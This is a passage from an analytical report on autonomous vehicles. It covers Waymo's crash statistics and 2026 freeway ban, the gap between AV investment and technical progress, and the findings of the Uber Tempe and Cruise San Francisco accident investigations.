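| Driverless miles | Reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths | Reduction in crashes with any injury |
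|---|---|---|
| 170.7 million | 92% | 82% |
| 220.6 million | 94% | 82% |
| More than 270 million | 95% | 82% |

The figure for all injuries is more reliable than the one for serious injuries, which depends on far fewer crashes. In the June 2026 data, Waymo counts 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 185 crashes instead of more than 1,000. Chance cannot explain a gap that large. Waymo reports 47 fewer serious-injury crashes over the 220 million miles to March 2026, which implies about 3 instead of an expected 50. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%, and the apparent improvement from 92% to 95% may be due to chance.

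Human crash rates are also uncertain, because drivers often don't report minor crashes, while companies must report their AVs' crashes to NHTSA. In 2023, Waymo suggested counting only the collisions that a human would normally report to the police. It had two of these in its first million miles. A benchmark that misses unreported human crashes makes people look safer than they are, so this error probably makes Waymo look worse by comparison.

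Other limits could favour Waymo. It chose the method and benchmarks, though it did some of the research with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Its cars drive only on urban roads it has mapped in advance, and the latest figures cover 5 of its 15 metro areas, so they don't show how the cars do in cities where it has just arrived. The human benchmarks exclude freeways. Some safety advocates call the data incomplete, as Hawkins reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*. Still, none of these limits seems large enough to account for the whole 82% reduction. On the streets where Waymo has driven longest, its cars very probably injure fewer people than human drivers would.

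Crash counts leave out anything that doesn't end in a crash, including cars that stop in the road and block other people.

### The power cut and remote assistance

California's rules call the staff who respond to a car's requests for guidance remote assistants. A remote assistant can give the car information or a new goal, but only a remote driver controls the vehicle in real time. Waymo needs enough assistants to respond to all the requests its cars send.

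During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests faster than its staff could answer them. Waymo had designed the cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but also to ask staff occasionally for confirmation. In a statement Brooks quotes, the company said it had added these checks out of caution when its fleet was small. Brooks guesses that about 1,000 cars were on the road that day.

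The Assembly paper reports that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to have vehicles moved, and were once kept on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets, and Waymo suspended the service and brought them back to its depots in waves.

Waymo responded with a software update that gives its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The cars therefore request confirmation less often, which also means that humans check fewer decisions in the conditions where the cars had been least confident. Brooks sees the confirmation check as a leftover from early testing that Waymo should have dealt with before it expanded.

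California's new rules address the phone calls more directly than the staffing. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and start moving their AVs out of an area within two minutes of an official's order. The rules also require companies to report each immobilisation, defined as a stop in a traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or drives it away. A car that waits five minutes for a remote assistant's answer and then carries on would not count, so many of the stops in December probably wouldn't have counted either. Companies still don't have to publish how often their cars ask for help, which is Brooks's key measure.

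### The freeway order

Waymo did not offer the public freeway rides until November 2025, five years after it opened in Phoenix. Police1 describes one of the first routes, 45 miles from near San Francisco's City Hall to San José's airport. Freeways don't have the pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights of city streets, but mistakes at freeway speed are more dangerous, and a car can't stop where it is when its software can't handle a situation.

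Roadworks proved difficult for Waymo's cars. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 and in June filed a recall report describing more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed work zones on freeways. It changed the software and resumed freeway rides later that year. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

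On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order covers driverless testing as well as passenger service, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. It still offers city rides and tests on freeways with a specialist at the wheel. The DMV has set no date for restoring permission, and Waymo must first show that its cars reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

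Before April 2026 the department could only suspend or revoke a company's whole permit, as it did to Cruise. The new rules let it limit the roads, hours, weather conditions or fleet size a company may operate with, so Waymo lost one part of its operating domain and kept the rest. That makes a setback less likely to end a company. A company can also stay in the same number of cities while its cars can do less in them.

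Waymo said the incident on Route 101 involved no collision or injury, so it would not have appeared in the crash statistics. It happened after the company had found the problem, reported it and released a fix. After Waymo's cars had driven 300 million miles, an unusual road layout could still confuse several of them at once, much as the dark signals had the year before.

### Progress beside funding

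Waymo's mileage grew every year from 2023, while Crunchbase's funding total for the industry halved after 2021, doubled in 2024 and halved again in 2025. The two series diverge most clearly in three periods.

Investors put more money into autonomous vehicles in 2021 than in any of the next four years, although Waymo was still about two years from its first million driverless miles. In 2023 funding was near its lowest, but Waymo's total driverless mileage rose sevenfold in under a year. In 2025 funding fell by half, according to Crunchbase, while Waymo's rides grew quickly and its total mileage reached almost eight times the mid-2024 figure. Judging the technology by its funding would have made someone too optimistic in 2021 and too pessimistic in 2023 and 2025.

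In 2026 investment instead outpaced progress. By April investors had put in more money than in any earlier full year, but mileage in Waymo's five oldest areas hardly grew from one quarter to the next, and by November its cars could no longer use freeways. Waymo did open nine new metro areas between February and September, so the money was at least paying for expansion.

The only long public series for other companies is California's testing record, which fits the funding figures a little better. The number of companies with permits to test with a safety driver fell from about 60 at the peak to 36 by June 2026. The number of companies trying to build AVs fell along with the number of investors willing to fund them, while most of the measurable progress came from a company whose parent kept funding it throughout.

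## Why funding and technical progress moved apart

Investors pay for what Waymo's cars will earn in the future, which the company's mileage to date does not measure. The price they will pay depends on the size of those earnings, how long they must wait for them, what else they could do with the money and whether someone will fund the company's next stage. These can all change while the cars keep improving, so funding could have fallen in 2022 even if investors had judged the engineering perfectly.

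### What a valuation implies about timing

A dollar that arrives in ten years is worth less than a dollar today, because an investor can earn a return on today's dollar in the meantime. Suppose a company that succeeds with robotaxis will be worth $200 billion, and investors want a return of 15% a year on something this risky. If success is certain but five years away, the company is worth $200 billion ÷ 1.15^5 today, or about $99 billion. If success is ten years away, it is worth $200 billion ÷ 1.15^10, or about $49 billion.

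Investors also have to multiply by the chance of success. The table gives the chance that would justify a price of $30 billion, roughly Cruise's valuation in early 2021.

| Years until success | Value today if success is certain | Chance that justifies $30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $99 billion | 30% |
| 10 | $49 billion | 61% |
| 15 | $25 billion | None, because even certain success is worth less |

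Two investors could therefore agree on a company's price while holding very different views of its technology. One might think robotaxis probably won't work, but will arrive soon if they do. The other might think they will probably work, but not for a decade. A five-year delay halves the company's value even if its chance of success and its eventual size stay the same, so a crash in prices doesn't necessarily mean the technology failed.

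Headline valuations also tend to be too high, because the newest investors' shares usually carry protections that older shares lack. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021), a review of research on these cycles, cites an analysis of 135 funding rounds at valuations above $1 billion, which estimated that the reported valuations were nearly 50% above fair value. On that basis, a company with a $30 billion headline valuation is worth about $20 billion, and the chances in the table fall by a third.

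Morgan Stanley's estimates of Waymo's value show how a delay can lower a valuation. In May 2017 the bank thought the company could be worth $70 billion, according to *Google Might Be Sitting on a $70 Billion Rival to Uber* (Shen, 2017). A year or so later its estimate was $175 billion, and in September 2019 it cut that to $105 billion. Bloomberg's *Waymo valuation slashed on autonomous vehicle tech delays* (2019) quotes the bank's analyst, Brian Nowak, as saying he had underestimated how long safety drivers would stay in the cars, though he was still optimistic about the long term. The bank had applied the method above to each future year's profit, according to Sherwood News' *Alphabet's self-driving car company loses 40% of its value* (2019). At 15% a year, a delay of a little over three and a half years would cut a valuation by 40% on its own. Nowak had also lowered his estimate of profits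 per ride, so the delay he had in mind was probably shorter.

Waymo opened a driverless service, and in February 2026 investors valued it at $126 billion. Anyone who had bought at a $175 billion valuation in 2018 would have lost money by then, even if they had correctly predicted that the cars would work. To earn 15% a year, they would have needed Waymo to be worth about $490 billion.

Estimates moved just as far for companies with no service. In 2015, another Morgan Stanley analyst, Adam Jonas, estimated that a Tesla ride service could be worth up to $244 per share. By 2018 his estimate was $95, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla's RoboTaxi Worth a Fraction of Waymo, Morgan Stanley Says* (2018).

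### Fear of being left out

Carmakers had a reason to invest in AV startups even if they thought the odds were poor. A stake in a startup works like an option, which is a right to buy something later without an obligation to. For a modest sum, the carmaker stays in the field and can decide in a few years whether to spend far more. It can lose only what it has paid, while the possible gain is very large.

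The possible gain looked enormous. Welch and Trudell recall that McKinsey predicted in 2019 that AVs could bring in $1.6 trillion a year by the end of the 2020s, and that in early 2020 the head of Cruise spoke of a trillion-dollar market. In 2017 Brookings wrote that every major carmaker wanted to move early, "or at least to avoid competitive disadvantage".

A race for a market that one firm will dominate produces heavy losses even if nobody makes a mistake. The $200 billion company described earlier, five years away with a 30% chance of existing, is worth $30 billion today. If ten firms have an equal chance of winning that prize, each can spend up to $3 billion without losing money on average. When the technology succeeds on schedule, nine of them still lose everything they spent. A carmaker might rationally spend more than $3 billion, because losing the race could also reduce its existing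 car sales. Together the ten could then spend more than the prize is worth.

Some of the AV record fits this account. General Motors and Ford bought into the sector within a year of each other. Ford's reason for leaving also fits. Its chief executive doubted that Ford would have to develop the technology itself, and a company that expects to buy driverless software from a supplier later has less to fear from coming last. Investors still talk this way. Elizabeth Todd, a lawyer whom Vidal and Gupta interviewed in 2026, called the sector a "winner takes most" environment, but she meant that the largest investments go to a few companies, which doesn't show that riders will end up with one service.

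Fear and optimism lead a board to approve the same purchase. Telling them apart would require knowing what odds the directors had in mind, which no carmaker has published.

### Cheap money and the general slump

Venture capital funds invested under $40 billion worldwide in 2009 and more than $250 billion in 2019. Janeway and colleagues give several reasons for the growth, including the falling cost of starting software companies, but they also think very low interest rates probably pushed pension funds and other institutions towards riskier investments. Investors could also sell their stakes unusually easily in 2021. F-Prime's *State of Robotics* (2024) found that mergers with listed shell companies made up 47% of exit activity in robotics that year. By 2023 there were no such mergers. Of 46 robotics companies that had gone public since 2019, only eight were still independent and worth more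 than $250 million at the end of 2023.

Higher interest rates reduce the value of distant profits most. If investors raise the return they want from 12% to 15%, a payoff five years away loses 12% of its present value, and one ten years away loses 23%. A rise in rates would therefore hurt an AV developer more than a software company that already had customers.

The table compares AVs with venture funding as a whole and with robots built for particular industries, such as warehouses, hospitals and defence. The totals for all venture funding are Crunchbase figures reported in Fortune (2023), Tech Brew's *2022 saw a historic decline in VC funding* (2023) and SiliconANGLE (2024). F-Prime's figures leave out Asia.

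| Billions of dollars | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All venture funding (Crunchbase) | 342 | 681 | 445 | 285 |
| AVs (Crunchbase) | – | 12.7 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| AVs (F-Prime) | 8.2 | 9.7 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Robots for particular industries (F-Prime) | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 4.1 |

According to Crunchbase, AV funding fell 55% from 2021 to 2023, while all venture funding fell 58%. By these figures, the AV bust was just part of a general slump, though AV funding fell sooner, dropping 54% in 2022 compared with 35% for the whole market.

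F-Prime's figures suggest that AV funding fell much more than venture funding overall or funding for other robots. Its AV total fell by 77% from 2021 to 2023. If it had fallen at the same rate as all venture funding, it would have dropped to about $4.1 billion, so the wider decline accounts for roughly three-quarters of the fall. The same calculation using other robots gives about $6.6 billion, or two-fifths of the fall. The gap is wider when measured from 2020, because all venture funding doubled in 2021 while F-Prime's AV total rose by only 18%. From 2020 to 2023, venture funding fell by 17% and AV funding by 73%.

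Funding for other robots is an imperfect benchmark for AV funding. F-Prime reports that experienced AV founders left to build robots with a shorter route to market, and any money that followed them would widen the gap between the two. Still, investors had doubts specific to AVs. F-Prime's *A Venture Capitalist's Perspective on Robotics* dates the steep decline of 2022 to when investors "began to question the paths to commercialization" of many AV companies.

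Cheap money also seems too weak to explain how high valuations rose. Janeway and colleagues cite a study of startups funded between 1987 and 1995, which found that doubling the money committed to venture funds raised valuations by 7% to 20%. A similar effect in 2021 could not explain why Cruise lost more than a third of its valuation in about a year. The effect may have been stronger in 2021, when so much of the money came from outside traditional venture funds.

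A large part of the recovery also reflected a general rise in venture funding. Axios (2026) reports that American companies raised $412.7 billion of venture capital in the first half of 2026, 15% more than in the whole of 2021, and that over 81% of it went into deals of at least $100 million. The total was more than two and a half times the 2025 pace. AV funding outside Waymo and the boat maker Saronic was about two-thirds above its 2025 pace, so most of the sector grew more slowly than venture funding overall.

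### Raising money before there is a product

A company with no revenue has to raise money repeatedly. Investors prefer to fund it in stages because they can stop if the results are bad. In *Financing Risk and Innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017) modelled the drawback, which they call financing risk. A healthy company can run out of money because each investor expects the others to stop funding it.

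Suppose an AV startup needs $1 billion to build a prototype that has a 20% chance of working. If it works, the company needs another $2 billion to launch a service that will be worth $10 billion. An investor who funds the company in stages, paying the $2 billion only if the prototype works, expects to make 0.2 × (10 − 2) − 1, or $0.6 billion. An investor who pays all $3 billion upfront and can't get any of it back expects to lose $1 billion, because the second payment is wasted four times out of five.

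But the first investor now depends on someone else providing the $2 billion. If the chance of that is 60%, the expected profit becomes 0.6 × 0.2 × 8 − 1, a small loss, and the first investor should refuse even though nothing about the car has changed. A safer company, with a 60% chance of a working prototype, could avoid this risk by raising all $3 billion at once and still be a good investment. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that financing risk does most harm to the most innovative companies, which investors can't afford to fund fully in advance.

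Venture funds also have a deadline for selling their investments, normally ten years after the fund starts, as Janeway and colleagues note. A fund that started in 2009 and backed Google's self-driving project, which began that year, would have reached that deadline in 2019, a year before the public could ride in driverless cars in Phoenix.

Several features of the AV slump fit this model. In F-Prime's data, total robotics funding fell by 59% between 2021 and 2023, but the earliest rounds fell by only about 27%. Companies that had already raised money and needed much larger sums bore most of the decline, and almost all AV money goes to such companies. Investors also moved towards companies likely to earn revenue sooner, with 80% of the AV money in 2023 going to trucking. When investors returned, they did so at about the same time. AV startups raised less than $800 million in the first four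 months of 2024, then nearly $2.7 billion in about seven weeks, mostly in a few large deals, according to Crunchbase figures republished by CryptoRank.

Cruise fits the model less well, because it depended on General Motors, which could have paid for the next stage but chose to buy back its own shares. Argo AI fits better, because Volkswagen left after Ford did and nobody replaced them. But two carmakers deciding to leave in the same week is a very small example of investors stopping together.

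Staged funding also explains why the gap between funding and progress was widest in 2025. Private AV funding outside China fell to $0.9 billion or $1.3 billion that year, according to different charts in F-Prime's *State of Robotics* (2026), while robotics as a whole raised a record $20.4 billion. F-Prime says AV companies were living on money they had already raised. Waymo had raised $5.6 billion in autumn 2024 and spent 2025 expanding. Funding totals count money in the year a company raises it, even though its cars improve later, as it spends the money.

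### Start-ups funded in hot markets

Investors often say that booms fund bad companies. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, tested this by following 12,285 American startups first funded between 1985 and 2004 to the end of 2010. They called a quarter hot if many startups received their first funding in it.

The chance of bankruptcy rose from 20% for startups funded in a fairly quiet quarter (the 25th percentile) to 35% for those funded in a fairly busy one (the 75th). But companies from busy periods that went public were worth $376 million on average when they listed, against $200 million for those from quiet periods. After adjusting for other differences, such as how much money the companies had raised, the gap between a fairly quiet quarter and a fairly busy one is $54 million. Companies from busy periods that went public also filed more patents,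 and other inventors cited those patents more often.

Startups funded in busy periods were slightly less likely to go public than those funded in quiet periods (10% against 13%), but those that did were worth more on average. Multiplying the share that went public by their average value gives roughly $38 million per startup funded in busy periods, compared with $26 million in quiet ones. This suggests that booms did not simply fund worse companies, since the winners should then have been smaller too.

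To check whether the money itself changed investors' choices, the study used the amount that buyout funds, which buy established companies, had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Pension funds tend to invest in buyout and venture funds together, so a good year for buyouts brings venture investors more cash for reasons unrelated to new inventions. The results held and were somewhat stronger. They also held when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared the same investors in hot and quiet markets, although only experienced investors got the larger successes.

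The study is a limited guide to AVs. Leaving out the internet boom years of 1998 to 2000 cuts the link it finds with failure by more than half. The sample also covers only venture-backed startups, while carmakers and Alphabet paid for the largest AV projects. The AV industry resembles the study's pattern, with many failures and one huge success, but Alphabet had funded that success since 2009, well before the boom. The independent startups that might count as successes, such as Wayve, valued at $8.5 billion, are too few to test the pattern.

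Experiments of this kind can hurt the careers of the people who work on them. Bai (2025), in *Venture Capital Cycles and the Startup Labor Market*, found that jobs created in hot venture markets end sooner, and that engineers and scientists who join startups in a boom advance more slowly in their careers over the next two to five years. Shorter jobs may also slow technical progress, since some of what a team has learned is lost when it breaks up.

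Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, argued that share prices can boom and crash without anyone being irrational. In their model, small companies try out a new technology while everyone else watches to learn how productive it is. If the estimate of its productivity rises far enough, the whole economy adopts the technology and can't go back.

Share prices start high because, if the technology disappoints, only shareholders in the new companies lose money, and investors can protect themselves by owning other shares. Once widespread adoption looks likely, a disappointment would hurt almost every business, so owning other shares no longer helps. Investors then want a higher return for holding any shares, especially those of the new companies, which pushes prices down. Good news about the technology outweighs this effect at first, but not later. Nobody in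 the model foresees the fall, and the rise and fall look like a bubble only to people who already know that the technology succeeded.

Pástor and Veronesi compared the model with American railways from 1830 to 1861 and the internet from 1992 to 2005. The NASDAQ, an index of mostly technology shares, fell much further than older companies' shares, and both reached their lowest point in 2002. The NASDAQ's tendency to move with the whole market doubled between 1997 and 2002. Railway shares fell more than others around 1857. These are only two cases, both involving technologies already known to have succeeded, and other theories also predict a boom and a fall. Economists still take the model seriously. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) reports that a whole conference at MIT discussed it in October 2025.

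The AV crash of 2022 doesn't match the model, in which prices fall because mass adoption is close. Ford gave up on Argo AI because adoption looked further away than it had thought. Robotaxis were still a tiny part of American transport at the time. If the model applies to AVs at all, the fall it describes is still to come, and Waymo's valuation could drop while robotaxis are spreading.

New technologies also do not always lead to speculative bubbles. Janeway and colleagues cite work by Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch on 58 technologies over 150 years, only some of which did. In their account, a bubble needed uncertainty about the technology's commercial promise, ordinary members of the public who could invest, and a story that led investors to the same beliefs. AVs had the story from about 2016, but the public could buy shares in few pure AV companies until the truck developers and lidar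 makers listed in 2020 and 2021. Those shares crashed, but Argo AI and Cruise never sold shares to the public, so this explanation covers only part of the industry.

### What the AV record can separate

Delays were reducing AV valuations before interest rates rose. Morgan Stanley cut its estimate of Waymo's value in 2019, two months after Cruise dropped its launch date, and in 2020 Zoox sold itself to Amazon for well under its earlier valuation. Interest rates were low throughout this period. Low rates then revived investment in 2021, but the delays remained. Rising rates also can't explain why AV funding fell so much further than funding for other robots in F-Prime's data, unless the payoff from AVs was much further away, which is itself a result of delay. The evidence therefore supports two causes that reinforced each other, a general slump and a growing belief that driverless services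 would arrive late.

Prices alone can't show whether investors expected the technology to arrive late or to fail. Suppose a company's payoff is ten years away and the discount rate rises from 12% to 15%. If the payoff is also delayed by five years and the chance of success halves, the company loses 81% of its value, about as much as Aurora, TuSimple and Embark lost in 2022. It also loses 81% if there is no delay but the chance of success falls to a quarter of what it was.

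## What accident investigations found about safety under commercial pressure

Investigations of two AV accidents, Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 and Cruise's crash in San Francisco in October 2023, are detailed enough to search for signs that a race to launch or a shortage of cash weakened safety. Investigators found that Uber had hardly any safety organisation and that Cruise's leaders handled the aftermath badly, but they did not attribute either failing to a budget.

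### The crash in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents independently of the regulators and assigns no legal blame. The crash sequence in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) starts 5.6 seconds before impact, when the sensors of a Volvo running Uber's driving software detected a woman about 350 feet away. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, far from any crosswalk. The Volvo was travelling at about 45 mph, at night, with one operator on board.

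Uber's software variously labelled the pedestrian as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist. Each time the label changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was crossing. Uber hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing outside crosswalks, although its operators had encountered people doing so and its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

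The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before any hard braking, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. If a crash was unavoidable after that second, the software would not brake hard to reduce the impact. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

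The car had Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path. Its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three, though Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

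Uber solved the problem after the crash by changing its own radars' frequency and agreeing with Volvo which system should take priority. Volvo's braking stayed on when tests resumed in December 2018. Uber was therefore able to fix the problem within nine months once it had a strong reason to. The NTSB attributed the original decision to technical complexity and did not say in its findings whether Uber was short of time.

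### One operator instead of two

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road while the other recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet that made the recording easier. Uber told the NTSB that this allowed it to use more test cars, since the same staff could now run up to twice as many.

This is the clearest cut in safety staffing on record at either company, because the second person could also spot a hazard or notice that the driver had stopped watching. Uber made the cut about five months before the crash, in a year when AV investment was at its peak by McKinsey's count. In a separate statement, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that Uber dropped the observer partly because "everything was going so well". He called this automation complacency, the tendency to stop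 watching a machine that rarely fails. Commercial pressure could also be part of the explanation, since a company that wants more cars on the road has a reason to believe that one operator is enough.

Uber also filmed its operators but rarely checked the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, retrained nine of them and dismissed the rest. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the Tempe operator. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and she glanced at her phone 23 times in the three minutes before the crash.

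Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people, and in Tempe it had 254 operators and 16 supervisors for 40 cars. The unit had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager, so the head of operations also managed safety, without experience in that role. A lack of money is unlikely to explain this, because a few safety managers would have cost very little compared with the unit's payroll.

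The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It said Uber contributed by assessing risk poorly, supervising operators weakly and lacking measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to an "inadequate safety culture". It also listed as contributing factors the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. None of its 19 findings mentions money, deadlines or competitors. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying Uber "did not make safety the top priority", which suggests something else came first but doesn't identify it. Arizona prosecutors had already decided that Uber was not criminally liable.

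Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and commissioned an outside review. When it restarted nine months later, it put two people in each car again and installed cameras that alerted a supervisor whenever the driver looked away for several seconds. It set up a safety department separate from the engineers and hired experienced safety managers to run it. It also limited testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

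Uber also began building a safety management system, a company-wide procedure for finding and controlling risks. It expected to finish by 2024 but was unwilling to fund its self-driving unit that long, and in December 2020 it agreed to hand the unit to Aurora.

### The accident in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street in central San Francisco against the signal, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody on board. The Nissan's driver fled. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to report on how the company had dealt with officials after the accident, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the accident itself. General Motors, Cruise's parent company, was also a Quinn Emanuel client. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).

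Exponent concluded that the robotaxi hit the woman at 18.6 mph and that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided her. The car then stopped briefly. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors detected only her raised leg, and the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after a side impact but to stay put after a frontal one. This car was already in the outermost lane, but Cruise's map had mislabelled the lane's edge, so the car drove on, dragging the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on.

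### What Cruise told officials

At 3:45 the next morning a Cruise engineer told colleagues that the car had moved after the impact. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met the mayor's office, NHTSA and the California DMV later that morning. Nobody asked about the dragging at those meetings, and Cruise's staff didn't mention it. According to Quinn Emanuel, they meant to play the full 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", but poor internet connections probably prevented officials from seeing all of it. That afternoon the city's police, fire and transport departments saw the video without interruption and asked about the dragging. The DMV learned of it from another agency.

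Cruise sent NHTSA the video the same day, but left the dragging out of the written report it filed that afternoon and another it filed ten days after the accident. It had made a paralegal mainly responsible for these reports. Only the 30-day report mentioned the dragging, and Quinn Emanuel says Cruise included it at General Motors' urging. Cruise showed journalists a clip that ended before the robotaxi hit the woman, and kept showing it even after it had the full video.

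The direct evidence of commercial pressure in Quinn Emanuel's report concerns what Cruise disclosed and has little bearing on how it built its cars. Cruise was trying to expand in San Francisco, and the first news stories blamed its car for the original collision. One executive wrote that Cruise was "under siege" and "drowning". Quinn Emanuel thought that leaders were so focused on correcting those stories that they neglected everything else. It also blamed poor leadership, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

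Quinn Emanuel said the evidence didn't show that Cruise's staff had tried to mislead regulators, but in 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Companies sometimes accept charges to avoid a trial, but an admission of this kind carries more weight than a report by the company's own lawyers, who interviewed no regulators. NHTSA also had Cruise amend four earlier crash reports that lacked details of how its software had performed, so the incomplete reporting wasn't limited to one crash.

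Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the law firm Quinn Emanuel quoted Cruise's internal messages at length but included nothing from General Motors' own discussions. Any evidence that headquarters was pressing Cruise to grow faster or spend less would probably be in those discussions. Quinn Emanuel and Exponent also excluded Cruise's wider safety processes from their work, so neither asked the questions about staffing and supervision that the NTSB had asked about Uber.

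### Penalties and job cuts

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled all 950 of its cars to correct the software. NHTSA later fined it $1.5 million for the incomplete reports, and the criminal case cost it $500,000. The CPUC fined it $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days the commission went without the full facts. Cruise had first offered $75,000. SFist (2024) reports that Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million. It also reports that the city's transport agency asked the commission to investigate the accident independently, but the commission declined and relied on Quinn Emanuel's report.

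In early December 2023, General Motors' chief executive, Mary Barra, promised to put Cruise right (Liedtke, 2023, *GM's Mary Barra set on 'righting the ship' at Cruise*). Nine days later, Cruise cut 24% of its jobs. Its operating loss before one-off charges fell by more than a third the next year.

Quinn Emanuel doesn't break down the job losses, so it's unclear from its report whether safety staff were affected more or less than others. Eleven employees who had some part in the briefings to regulators also left the company. But the cuts made it harder to find out what had happened. Two remote assistants had told a Cruise colleague in October that they saw the accident unfold, and one mentioned hearing the bumps. Quinn Emanuel learned about them only after the layoffs, and then one declined an interview and the other didn't reply. Some contractors who had gone to the scene also refused to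 talk after losing their jobs. The investigation never established exactly what the remote assistance team saw that night, according to Fortune (2024).

Cruise told the CPUC's investigators and the public that it had changed. Claims Journal's *GM’s Self-Driving Cruise Unit To Pay $112K for Delaying Crash Report* (2024) quotes it as having taken "important steps to improve our leadership, processes and culture". Quinn Emanuel recommended that a chief safety officer or senior engineer, together with a lawyer, approve every accident report. The deal with prosecutors required a safety compliance programme with annual reports for three years. About a month after that deal, General Motors stopped funding robotaxis, so the programme no longer had a taxi service to improve.

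### Racing to launch or running out of money

The timing suggests that a shortage of money did not cause these failures. Cruise made its cuts after its accident, which happened in a year when it was planning to expand fast. Uber removed the second operator from its cars when investors were eager to fund AVs, and said it did so to run more cars.

The evidence therefore points more to pressure to expand than to pressure to save money, but only Uber's staffing change links the pressure to expand to a specific safety measure. At Cruise, the documents link it to what managers told officials after the accident, but they don't show that a launch date caused the faulty map or the misjudged side impact. Cruise would have needed to compete for riders even with less generous investors, so proof that it rushed would not show that cheap money was to blame.

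Other explanations fit the same facts. Luu, who published an annotated summary of Quinn Emanuel's report, argues that the conduct the report condemned is normal at technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large ones would have been. On that view, people brought the habits of ordinary software work to a field where mistakes injure people, which could happen even at a company under no commercial pressure. Uber's lack of a safety department fits this explanation at least as well as it fits a competitive race.

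Two accidents are also a poor sample for estimating how much commercial pressure raises the risk. Investigators examined these companies because of their accidents. A company that had no accident would have no such report, whether it hurried or not.

The risk from spending cuts is harder to observe in this industry because companies that lost their funding usually took their cars off the road. Argo AI closed, and Cruise never restarted its driverless taxis. An AV company can't easily run a full fleet with half the safety staff, because regulators can withdraw its permit and each taxi loses money. Spending cuts could do more harm where a product stays in use after its maker runs short of money, but these two investigations don't cover such a case.

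### Companies that kept their funding

Waymo has had the steadiest funding of any AV company, and in the cities where it has operated longest, its crash record is better than that of human drivers. Alphabet's patience may explain that record. Waymo could spend eleven years on the project before opening to the public, while a company that needed new investors every year or two had a reason to show progress sooner.

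But Uber's self-driving unit and Cruise also had rich parent companies. By the time of its accident, Cruise had received billions of dollars from General Motors over seven years. Uber employed more than 1,000 people to work on self-driving. Neither operation had good safety management, so steady funding is clearly not enough to ensure it. Steady funding also didn't prevent Waymo's failures during the San Francisco power cut and at freeway roadworks.

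Safety may also help a company secure funding, because a company that avoids serious accidents keeps its permits and can raise money more easily. Waymo's record may have helped keep its funding steady. Amazon has also kept funding Zoox, but Zoox has carried far fewer passengers than Waymo, so its record is weak evidence of whether patient owners produce safer cars. The investigations don't report any company's safety budget for any year, so spending can't be compared with accidents.

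The parent company may matter for reasons that have little to do with money. General Motors had long experience with road-safety regulators and seems to have pushed Cruise to disclose the dragging. But it let Cruise run largely independently, and Quinn Emanuel found that many of Cruise's senior people did not understand what regulators needed to know.

### What the accidents cost

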